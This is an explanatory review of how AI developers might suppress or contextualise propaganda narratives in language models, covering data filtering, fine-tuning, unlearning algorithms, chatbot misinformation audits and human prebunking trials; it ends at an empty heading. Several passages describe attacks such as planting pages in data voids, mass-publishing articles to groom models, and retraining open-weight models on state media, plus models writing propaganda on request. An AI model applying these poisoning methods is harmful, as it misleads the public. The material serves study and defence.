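# Teaching AI models to explain manipulative narratives or making them forget: what the evidence shows

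## What suppressing a narrative and putting it in context mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, much of it from the open web. Some of that text is propaganda, so a model can answer a question about a war or a vaccine by repeating, as fact, a story that a government or a hoaxer spread.

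Developers can suppress a manipulative narrative or put it in context. Suppression means any method that aims to stop the model from knowing or producing the narrative. Developers can remove documents before training, make the finished model forget the narrative, or train it to refuse. With contextualisation, the knowledge stays in the model, and the developer trains or prompts it to discuss the narrative while explaining where it comes from, how it persuades people and what the evidence shows.

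### Claims, narratives and techniques

A claim is a single statement that someone can check. "NATO admitted fourteen countries between 1999 and 2020" is a true claim. "Ukraine was about to join NATO when Russia invaded in February 2022" is a false one. NATO had declared in 2008 that Ukraine would join one day, but it had not set a date or invited it to join.

A narrative is a recurring explanation that names actors, assigns blame and makes a contested or false claim seem coherent. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (Makovska and Fletcher, 2026) describes one in which NATO's expansion forced Russia into war against Ukraine, which shifts responsibility away from the government that ordered the invasion. Much of the material in this narrative is true, since NATO did expand and Russian leaders did object. The misleading part is the claim that this forced Russia to invade, and a fact-checker who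 corrects false statements one at a time may never address it.

A manipulation technique makes a claim persuasive whether or not it is true, and can be used on any subject. For example, the question "Why did NATO expansion force Russia to invade Ukraine?" contains a false presupposition because it takes a disputed cause for granted. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) list false presupposition along with hedged assertion ("some experts believe"), invented citations, emotive language in place of evidence, false balance between fringe and well-supported views, and hints of causation from timing ("shortly after the vaccine rollout, deaths increased"). They argue that models absorb these patterns from web text, so deleting particular falsehoods does not remove the patterns.

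### Where a developer can intervene

Training starts with pretraining. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right word slightly more likely. Repeated over trillions of words, this gives the model its language and most of its knowledge. Before pretraining, a developer can filter the data by dropping documents. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a case in which developers excluded web domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. They reasoned that Russian law suppresses alternative views on some subjects, so the surviving text mostly carries the state's view. Developers can also rewrite harmful documents as explanatory ones and keep them in the data.

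In the next stage, fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a much smaller set of questions with good answers, or on people's ratings of its answers. The model can learn either to refuse or to explain. Raza and colleagues use this stage for model immunisation. They mix in false claims, each marked false and paired with a correction, as 5 to 10% of the fine-tuning text.

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour from a finished model. The developer collects a forget set, such as answers that repeat the narrative, and a retain set of answers worth keeping. Training then makes the forget-set answers less likely while trying to keep the retain-set answers as likely as before. This takes far less computation than pretraining again on cleaner data.

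The last place to act is the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. A developer can add a standing instruction to check the premise of every question without changing the model's weights. Such interventions are quick, but they can also go wrong quickly. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, recall that xAI acknowledged that a change to the response software of its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a specific political topic. Web search also works through the prompt, because the chatbot retrieves pages that the model reads before answering. A propaganda site that the developer filtered out of the training data can still reach the model this way.

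### One question, four answers

A model asked why NATO expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine may simply repeat the question's framing. Google's Gemma-12B did roughly that when Makovska and Fletcher asked it a nearly identical question before an unlearning experiment. It replied that Russia perceived NATO's expansion as a direct threat and a potential encirclement, and that this perception contributed to the conflict. The answer looks careful because it mostly reports what Russia perceived, but it never challenges the premise that Russia was forced to invade.

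Refusing to answer avoids repeating the propaganda, but it doesn't help the person asking, who may be a student writing an essay on the war or someone who has just heard the story from a relative. Makovska and Fletcher treat refusal as a failure for this reason.

A model can also suppress a narrative more subtly, by omitting it. If a user asks about NATO's role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the model might answer that the Russian government wanted to restore control over Ukraine and denied its sovereignty, without mentioning NATO. This is a reasonable account of the war, but the user cannot tell whether the model assessed the NATO explanation or had no information about it.

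A contextualised answer would start with the premise, explaining that the Russian government has used this explanation to justify the invasion and that "forced" presents one government's decision as a reaction to someone else's. Then it would give the evidence on both sides. NATO had enlarged, and in December 2021 Russia demanded that it stop. But Ukraine had no invitation to join, and Vladimir Putin had published an essay that July calling Russians and Ukrainians one people. Russia also didn't invade Finland when it joined NATO in 2023, although this more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia. The answer would add that scholars still disagree about how much enlargement contributed to the invasion.

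Commercial chatbots already produce answers like this. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six of them why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six rejected the premise, and Gemini traced the claim to a Russian campaign to deflect blame. The order of an answer also matters. NPR did not count Meta AI's answer as a debunk when it was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. The chatbot attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never reported it, and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

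### Four threats

The best answer depends on who is asking and on how the narrative entered the conversation. The most familiar danger is that a chatbot presents a narrative to an ordinary user as fact. Often the user has innocently included the narrative in the question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) cites earlier research in which questions framed this way misled models even when they had the corrective facts available. A model therefore needs to detect the false premise in a question as well as have the facts to correct it.

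Other users ask models to write propaganda, and models can do it. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reports on experiments in which GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral wrote propaganda with loaded language, flag-waving and appeals to fear. Refusal makes much more sense with these users, and a clear explanation of how a technique works could teach them to use it.

A third danger concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and retrain them. The developer's standing instructions no longer apply to a downloaded copy, so the risk depends on how much training it takes to introduce a narrative or restore a suppressed one. Waight and colleagues trained the open-weight model Llama 2 13b further on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese-language prompts were more favourable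 to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The experiment was meant to imitate a different mix of pretraining data, but a propagandist with the weights could follow the same steps.

Someone with no access to a model's weights can also feed it false pages, through search or training data. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) set up 56 data voids (topics with little or no reliable coverage online) and published one page for each. Content from these pages appeared in 31% of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and in 42.3% when the page was on a site with medium or high visibility to search engines. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used. Sceptical wording in the user's question made little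 difference.

Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, to news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They make up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language portion, and there are about 41 times as many of them as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

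Filtering by website would miss most of the matched documents, because only 12% came from a known government or news domain. In *SWARM* (2026), a set of 2,183 search results in nine languages that trained coders checked for Russian propaganda narratives, a domain blocklist also missed most of the documents supporting those narratives, because mainstream sites carried such content too. Filtering can also remove much of the data available in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media account for up to 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur, which is already scarce.

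### How often current models repeat false narratives

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks online falsehoods, regularly audits the leading chatbots. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that 35% of their answers repeated false claims in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explained that developers had given chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions over that year. Part of the earlier, lower rate therefore came from chatbots declining to answer.

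The series' results also vary a good deal. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found that in July 2025 chatbots repeated false claims in 20% of responses, gave no answer in 5% and debunked the claims in 75%. The combined failure rate was 25%, down from 40% the month before. For January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate above 28%, based on eleven chatbots and ten claims. With so few claims, the choice of claims alone can change the result.

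The NPR test, which NewsGuard helped run in July 2026, covered 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran or by actors aligned with them. The chatbots received each narrative both as a neutral question and as a question that assumed the story was true. They debunked about three-quarters of the narratives.

The British think tank Demos took 50 more obscure narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 52% of answers from five models rejected or debunked the claims in some way, while 16.6% repeated the propaganda. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was sanctioned. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral said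 its raw model differs from its finished product. Both objections make the percentages a less reliable guide to what the public sees now. The 30.9% still matters because counting only endorsements would miss the problem with those answers.

### LLM grooming or missing sources

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat false narratives. One explanation is LLM grooming, in which someone publishes huge numbers of articles online so that models will absorb them in training or find them in search. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites, is the most common suspect. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the sites as republishing material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* cites a figure of more than 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated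 the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different number. Working from Manchester and Bern, they put 13 prompts repeatedly to four chatbots and coded 416 answers by hand. They found that 21 answers, or 5%, supported the disinformation. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers, four of which used the citation to back a false claim. All 34 followed very specific prompts on matters that mainstream outlets had barely covered. They conclude that data voids explain the problem better than grooming, and they criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full prompt set, choosing obscure prompts and mixing claims that chatbots had repeated with claims they had flagged.

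Their low rate is good evidence that ordinary users seldom met this material in spring 2025. It is weaker evidence about grooming, because a network that publishes millions of articles would be expected to surface on topics nobody else has written about. Guerra and colleagues have since shown that an attacker can create such a gap on purpose and fill it with one page. Lawfare accordingly describes both mechanisms at work. Citations also show only what a chatbot found in search, not what its weights contain.

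The best evidence about the weights concerns Chinese state media, which may never have been aimed at language models. Messing, a co-author of the study by Waight and colleagues, repeated its core tests on current models. These models completed distinctive state-media phrases at much higher rates than the older models did, and all of them still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

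A shortage of good sources doesn't fully explain why models repeat misinformation either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it published on the claims. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that most sources chat assistants cited were highly credible, but it also counted about 130 disinformation sources on the Russia-Ukraine war, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. More good sources probably still help. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data, which is a reason to add material as well as remove it.

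### Five tests

A method can do well against one of these threats and badly against another, so comparing suppression with contextualisation requires several measures.

1. Fewer endorsements. The model should less often present a false narrative as credible. Discussion must not count as endorsement, which is harder to score than it sounds: in *SWARM*, smaller models used as graders mistook documents about a narrative for documents supporting it.
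2. Transfer to rewordings and new narratives. Makovska and Fletcher ask about the same frame directly, as something "some commentators claim", beside a rival explanation, and with the countries reduced to letters. A harder version uses narratives that were absent from training.
3. Durability under further training. Relearning, the return of unlearned material after a little more training, matters most for open-weight models.
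4. Useful answers to legitimate questions. Historians, teachers and fact-checkers need to ask about propaganda. Raza and colleagues warn that aggressive immunisation might make a model refuse them.
5. No added help to a propagandist. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. It needs its own test because, as Raza and colleagues point out, a model may correctly say that the Earth is round and still write flat-earth material when someone asks it to argue the case.

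## What prebunking trials show about people

Raza and colleagues took the idea of immunising a model from psychology. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have tried to protect people against persuasion by first exposing them to a weakened form of it, roughly as a vaccine does with disease. Most researchers now call this prebunking. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in the trials. The main dispute about the results arises because someone can catch more falsehoods simply by distrusting everything, and it applies to tests of models too.

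### Inoculation theory

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the founding experiment in 1961. They picked beliefs their students had probably never heard anyone question, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. They suspected such beliefs would be easy to overturn because nobody had practised defending them. Some students got arguments for the belief, while others got a few arguments against it, each with a refutation. When the students later read a strong attack, those who had seen the refutations held on to the belief better.

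*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes the two parts of the theory that grew out of this work. People first get a warning that someone will try to change their minds. Then they see a weak form of the attacker's argument and the reasons it fails. The warning should make them want to defend themselves, and the refutation gives them arguments to use. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which such messages protected attitudes better than purely supportive messages did, even when the later attack used arguments the message had not refuted.

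*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* points out that the original theory assumes the belief being protected is correct. That assumption is safe for beliefs about toothbrushing, but much less safe for beliefs about a war or a new vaccine, where many people already believe something false.

Partly for this reason, researchers now distinguish between prebunking a claim and prebunking a technique. A claim prebunk might tell people that they will soon see a petition suggesting that scientists disagree about global warming, and explain why the petition is misleading. A technique prebunk might explain scapegoating with a few made-up examples and leave viewers to spot it for themselves. Technique prebunks can cover stories that nobody has invented yet, and their makers don't have to decide what is true.

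The drawback is that a post can be manipulative but true, or false but calmly worded. According to *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, researchers in this field have mostly chosen test posts that use a manipulation technique, whether or not the posts were false. Direct comparisons of falsehood and manipulation are rare. *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance* compared videos about false facts, misleading rhetoric, and both, and found no significant difference between them.

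### Videos in the laboratory and on YouTube

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known trials, reported in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. Working with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, they made five 90-second videos, each about one manipulation technique. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains the technique and gives harmless, funny examples, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

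In six randomised studies, 6,464 Americans watched either one of the videos or a clip about freezer burn. (The six samples listed in the paper add up to 6,484.) They then rated ten invented social media posts, each shown at random in a manipulative version or a neutral version on the same subject. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether the post used the technique, whether it was trustworthy and whether they would share it. The main measure was discernment, the gap between a person's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts.

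The table gives the gains in discernment from the first five studies as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. With a d of 0.2, the average person who watched the video did better than about 58% of the control group, and with a d of 0.5, better than about 69%.

| Video | Spotting the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
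|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

People learned to name the technique fairly well, but what they trusted and what they said they would share changed much less, by about the same amount. The sixth study tested the emotional-language video again a year later and found larger effects on all three measures, ranked in the same order. None of these studies measured behaviour, since nobody shared anything.

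The researchers then ran two of the videos as adverts on YouTube. About 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of them one headline and asked which technique, if any, it contained. In total, 22,632 people answered, including a matched control group that had seen no video.

Correct answers rose by about 5% on average, slightly less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. The gain also varied a lot between headlines. Viewers did clearly better on one that offered a false choice between improving education and dealing with crime, but no better on one about an airline's heartwarming treatment of its passengers. Every headline contained a manipulation technique, so viewers who had just become quicker to see manipulation anywhere would also have scored higher. This part of the study therefore doesn't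 show whether viewers got better at recognizing the techniques.

### The Instagram study

A trial on Instagram found a much larger gain. For *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed a 19-second video to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The video warned about emotional manipulation, using a fake headline linking yoga to cancer as an example. Between one and ten days later, users saw another headline with a poll asking whether it was fearmongering or a false dilemma. The researchers collected 806 answers, half of them from a control group. About 60% of the viewers correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38% of the control group, a gain of 21 percentage points. Five months later the gap was 22 points.

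This result is weak evidence. The question had two options, so people who guess would get half the answers right, and a control group at 38% suggests that the question was misleading or confusing. Instagram's advertising tools do not allow true random assignment, so the researchers sensibly used birth months instead, with people born in April, July and October as the control group. But among people shown the video, they polled only viewers who had watched at least half of it, about 12% of the people it reached, while the control group was not filtered for patience in this way. Fewer than 1% of the people polled answered. The poll also had no neutral headline.

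The follow-up probably reached different people from the first poll, so it doesn't show whether anyone remembered the lesson for five months. The study also measured one real behaviour, clicking a link to learn more. This happened in 0.31% of the poll's showings, against 0.11% in the control group. The same selection could explain this difference, since people who sit through an advert are probably also more likely to click on one. Google Jigsaw paid for the study and helped plan it.

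### How long the lesson lasts

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how long the effects of prebunking last. It reports five experiments with 11,759 people. The experiments tested a text, a game and a video, and measured the effect immediately, after eight or nine days, and after 29 days.

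The text was a claim prebunk about climate change. Participants estimated what share of scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and later read a misleading petition that disputes this. The petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80% among participants who hadn't read the prebunk, while the estimate rose from 85% to 92% among those who had. Compared with the control group, the prebunk's effect was d = 0.74 immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days.

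The effect of the game, *Bad News*, faded faster. Measured by how reliable people found misleading posts, it fell from 0.78 to 0.24 within nine days and was no longer statistically significant. The effect of the video about emotional language started lower, at about 0.30, but was still 0.23 after 29 days. These figures don't allow a fair comparison between formats, because the text prepared people for one specific attack while the game and the video taught general techniques. Maertens and colleagues think the narrower lesson may be easier to remember, and they cite a meta-analysis in which prebunks of particular content had larger effects than prebunks of techniques.

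The researchers also tested what makes the effect last. Classical theory gives a large role to threat, the feeling that one's beliefs are under attack. Nine days after the video, some participants watched a booster that repeated the warning without the lesson, and others watched one that repeated the lesson without the warning. At 29 days, the effect was 0.26 in the group that got the warning booster, hardly above the 0.23 in the group that got no booster. It was 0.44 in the group that got the lesson booster. How much of the original lesson people could recall predicted the lasting effect better than how motivated they said they were.

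### Skill or suspicion

Many of these trials don't report how well people tell false posts from real ones. If a trial asks only about false posts, and people rate them as less reliable after a prebunk, they may have learned to recognise falsehood or they may have become more suspicious of everything. Of the 42 studies in a 2023 meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 31 reported how credible people found misinformation, but only 12 reported how well they told it from real information. In 35 of the studies, the researchers took their measurements immediately after the lesson.

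Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two possibilities. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues made the case for applying it to fake news. It needs two numbers for each group: H, the share of false items that people call false, and F, the share of true items that they also call false. From these come a measure of skill, d′, and a measure of response bias, c:

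d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means people are better at telling true from false. A lower c means they call things false more readily, whether or not those things are false.

Suppose that before a prebunk people call 60% of false items false, along with 30% of true ones. Then z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −0.52, which gives a d′ of 0.78 and a c of 0.14. Afterwards they call 75% of false items false, along with 46% of true ones. Now z(H) is 0.67 and z(F) is −0.10, so d′ is still about 0.78 while c has dropped to −0.29. People catch more false items because they have become more suspicious, not because they have become better at telling true from false.

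This matters more outside the laboratory, where most news is true. If one item in twenty is false, a person who reads 2,000 items sees 100 false ones and 1,900 true ones. With the change in the example, that person would reject 15 more false items and 304 more true ones.

Subtracting one rating from the other does not fully solve the problem. Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, argues that differences between average ratings can grow when only the bias has changed. The same can happen with percentages. People who call 20% of false items and 5% of true items false have nearly the same d′ as people who call 60% and 30% false, but the gap is 15 points for the first group and 30 for the second. The discernment scores in the table above are differences of this kind.

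### Reanalysing the games

The sharpest criticism concerns *Bad News*, a game that more than a million people have played. Players pretend to spread misinformation, winning followers through techniques such as impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. *Good News about Bad News*, a randomised trial, reported that the game lowered people's reliability ratings of misleading posts (d = 0.60). When critics ran a signal-detection analysis on the players' ratings, they found a negligible improvement in telling true from false (0.09) and a larger shift towards calling everything false (0.47).

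*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) brings together this and other reanalyses of the game, many of which show the same pattern. An early study of about 14,000 online players was an exception, but it used true headlines so famous that people already rated them close to the top of the scale. Another exception was a study in India, where 1,002 people improved by 0.45. It showed everyone one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier.

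Seabrooke and colleagues therefore repeated the Indian study with 150 people and swapped the sets for half of them. Their measure of skill, the chance that a person rates a true headline as more reliable than a false one, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. Suspicion did not rise significantly either. The study could have missed a small effect, and each test contained only two true headlines, which is little evidence of how people treat true news. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* compared the game with Tetris and also found no difference in people's ability to tell true from false.

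The proponents have answered with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) applied the critics' method to 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without increasing response bias.

The psychologist Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, says this moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. He still has doubts because all the data come from one extended research group. If its test items share a flaw, such as false posts that are more obviously manipulative than real misinformation, adding more of its studies does not remove the flaw. He also cites an independent study by Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) as evidence that inoculation only raises suspicion.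 However, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* is about fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. It does show that interventions other than prebunking also risk causing general distrust.

Some of the suspicion may also come from the experiments themselves. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, notes that people may become more sceptical when a study shows them many false items. But this cannot explain a difference between two groups who saw the same items.

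Technique videos probably give people a small amount of real skill. The evidence is weaker for *Bad News* played once on its own. The game may work better with practice. Seabrooke and colleagues report that other researchers added exercises in which players judged items and learned whether they were right. In one of those experiments, with 882 people, skill rose by 0.19 and players became slightly less suspicious.

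### Labels and ratings in twelve countries

In the largest recent test, skill and suspicion rose together. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, surveyed 19,735 people aged 45 and over. Participants watched a video on scapegoating, taking things out of context or discrediting opponents, or they watched highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. Google had shown the same videos widely before the 2024 European elections, and Google and Google Jigsaw funded the research.

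Participants then rated how manipulative each item in a series was and picked a technique from a list that included "None of the above". After the 50-second scapegoating video, they labelled scapegoating correctly more often (d = 0.36) but were worse at recognising neutral items as neutral (d = 0.20). Going by the spread of scores, that is roughly 14 more correct answers per hundred manipulative items and 8 more false alarms per hundred neutral ones. The other two videos had the same two effects, which extended to techniques the video had not covered.

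The combined score that Biddlestone and colleagues report for this task should be set aside because it counts false alarms as improvement. It is the share of correct answers on manipulative items minus the share of correct answers on neutral items. Someone who answers every item correctly therefore scores zero, while someone who calls every item scapegoating gets the highest possible score. The reported gain of 0.38 is weak evidence of better skill.

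The ratings are more reassuring, because the 50-second videos made people rate manipulative items as more manipulative without changing their ratings of the matching neutral items. But the gains in discernment were tiny, between 0.08 and 0.12, and when countries were analysed separately, they appeared only in Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the list of techniques, some of them unfamiliar, may have confused people into picking a label. They also consider the possibility that viewers of a short video apply its lesson too widely.

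Sharing intentions shifted in favor of neutral items over manipulative ones, mostly because people became more willing to share the neutral ones. The scapegoating video also made them slightly more willing to share items that used scapegoating.

Even a real gain in spotting manipulation techniques may not help people judge what is true. In a 2024 paper that van der Linden and colleagues cite, Gordon Pennycook and others tested inoculation together with an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to think about whether something is true. Inoculated people got better at spotting emotional manipulation, but not at telling true headlines from false ones unless they also had the prompt. Van der Linden and colleagues present this as support for combining the two. It is also a reason for caution about using technique videos alone, since true news is often emotional too.

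Prebunks that address a subject directly may work a little better. In the trial *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one inoculation helped people identify false statements that argue for delaying climate action. The effect was only 0.11, but the inoculation did not make people more distrustful of true statements.

### Warning before or correcting after

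The alternative to prebunking is debunking, which corrects a claim after people have seen it. Corrections often arrive late and miss many of the people who saw the original story. Some people also keep relying on a claim after accepting that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A prebunk avoids these problems if it reaches people in time, but someone has to guess what misinformation they will see.

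In direct comparisons, prebunking has not outperformed debunking. AlphaGalileo's *Misinformation and disinformation* summarises a study led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on false claims about climate change and COVID-19 vaccines. Both methods reduced people's agreement with the claims and their willingness to share them, but debunking worked slightly better. The researchers suspect this is because a debunk offers concrete evidence against a particular story, while their prebunks only alerted people to common misleading strategies.

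Debunking can also make people more suspicious of true statements. *Timing Matters* (2026) reports four experiments in which 3,066 people judged true and false statements about Russia's war against Ukraine. Corrections lowered trust in the false statements and, to some extent, in the true ones, according to *What Really Works Against Disinformation?* from the Prague University of Economics and Business.

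A chatbot's contextualised answer is more like a debunk than a prebunk. The user has usually seen the story already and is asking about it, so the chatbot can give specific evidence. It can also name the technique, as a prebunk would.

### From people to models

In the original theory, a warning makes people feel threatened, which motivates them to defend their beliefs. Fine-tuning has no equivalent, since it only adjusts weights and the model has no prior wish to resist. But in experiments with boosters, repeating the lesson helped people much more than repeating the threat, which did little, so this difference is less of an obstacle to applying prebunking to models.

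Human forgetting, however, is a poor guide to how long a model's training will last. People forget a lesson over weeks, even if nobody challenges it. A model's weights don't change until someone trains it again, so it needs no booster before then. Further training could undo the lesson, but the human trials don't show how much it would take. Their effect sizes don't carry over either, because a viewer gets 90 seconds of instruction, while a developer can train a model on thousands of examples with correct answers.

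That kind of training is more like the feedback exercises added to *Bad News* than like a video. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game fails partly because it spends so little time on what true news looks like. If the same holds for models, a training set of false claims and corrections should also include true claims that sound suspicious, with answers that confirm them. Whether it holds needs to be tested on models, and a 2026 "playbook" experiment has tested people and models together.

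The lesson about measurement applies even if models don't learn as people do. The NewsGuard audits and the NPR test used only false stories, so, like the YouTube headlines, they measured H but not F. A chatbot that rejected the premise of every question would get a perfect score on these tests. To catch this, a test also needs true claims in equally loaded wording, such as a hostile question about why NATO took in fourteen countries between 1999 and 2020.

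## How a narrative is unlearned, and what remains

Psychologists can only add a lesson to what people have already heard, but developers can also try to remove something a model has learned. They do this by training the model on a forget set of unwanted answers and a retain set of answers worth keeping. Several algorithms use this approach, and they differ mainly in how strongly they suppress the unwanted answers and in what they preserve.

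### Pushing answers away

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right text a low probability. For an answer with probability p, the loss is −log p. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, instead adjusts the weights to increase the loss on each answer in the forget set, which makes those answers less likely.

This loss has no upper limit, so the algorithm can always increase it further. It is about 7 when an answer's probability is one in a thousand and about 14 when the probability is one in a million. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple classifier in which each step moves the model by about the same amount even when the unwanted answer has practically disappeared. The same weights produce all of a language model's other text, which soon turns into gibberish,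 a failure Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

Gradient difference tries to prevent collapse by adding the ordinary loss on the retain set:

loss = −(loss on forget set) + (loss on retain set)

Reducing this total makes the forget-set answers less likely and the retain-set answers more likely. It works better than gradient ascent alone, but the first term can still fall without limit. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried four methods on models they had trained on invented author biographies. After only two passes through the forget set, the models began to produce gibberish, such as "running running running" at the end of an answer about a writer's plans. This happened even with methods that used a retain set.

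Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, weakens the push as an answer becomes less likely. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, but it uses only the worse ones, which here are the forget set. For each of them,

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the answer's probability in the original model and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. As p approaches zero, so does the loss, and it cannot go any lower. The push on each answer equals the push from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

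w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

The weight starts at 1, because p and p₀ are equal before unlearning. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.18 once an answer is ten billion times less likely than before. A 50-token answer reaches that point when each token (a word or part of a word) is only about 37% less likely, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only roughly logarithmically under NPO. NPO therefore greatly delays collapse but doesn't rule it out. In tests on the invented authors, only NPO with a retain loss made the model convincingly forget 10% of them while keeping most of its other abilities.

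*OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing methods, also describes NPO as more stable in training than gradient difference. But Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, ranked nine methods on two models that handle both images and text, tuning the settings separately for each method. NPO came last on both models, while gradient difference came first on one and second on the other. They also found that changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, could reverse the order of two methods. A method's success on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work on another.

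### Why a narrative is harder to specify than a fact

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, fine-tuned models on this text, and then tried to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. This is an unusually well-defined target because the researchers knew every sentence that had taught the model about each author. They could also train a second model without those sentences and check whether the unlearned model behaved like it.

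No such list exists for the story that NATO forced Russia to invade Ukraine. A model may have absorbed it from speeches, news reports, history books and even fact-checks that quote it, and pretraining a second model without any of these sources would cost far too much. Much of the narrative is also true, so a developer who made the model less likely to produce any sentence about NATO's enlargement would remove accurate history along with the propaganda.

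Unlearning a narrative also has a different goal. A model that has forgotten an invented author can answer "I don't know", but one that has unlearned a narrative should still be able to explain it without endorsing it. Ideally the retain set would contain such explanations, but Maini and colleagues expect that finding a suitable retain set will be a challenge outside the laboratory. Their benchmark covers the unlearning of information about particular people and leaves out the unlearning of behaviour.

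### The LENS experiment

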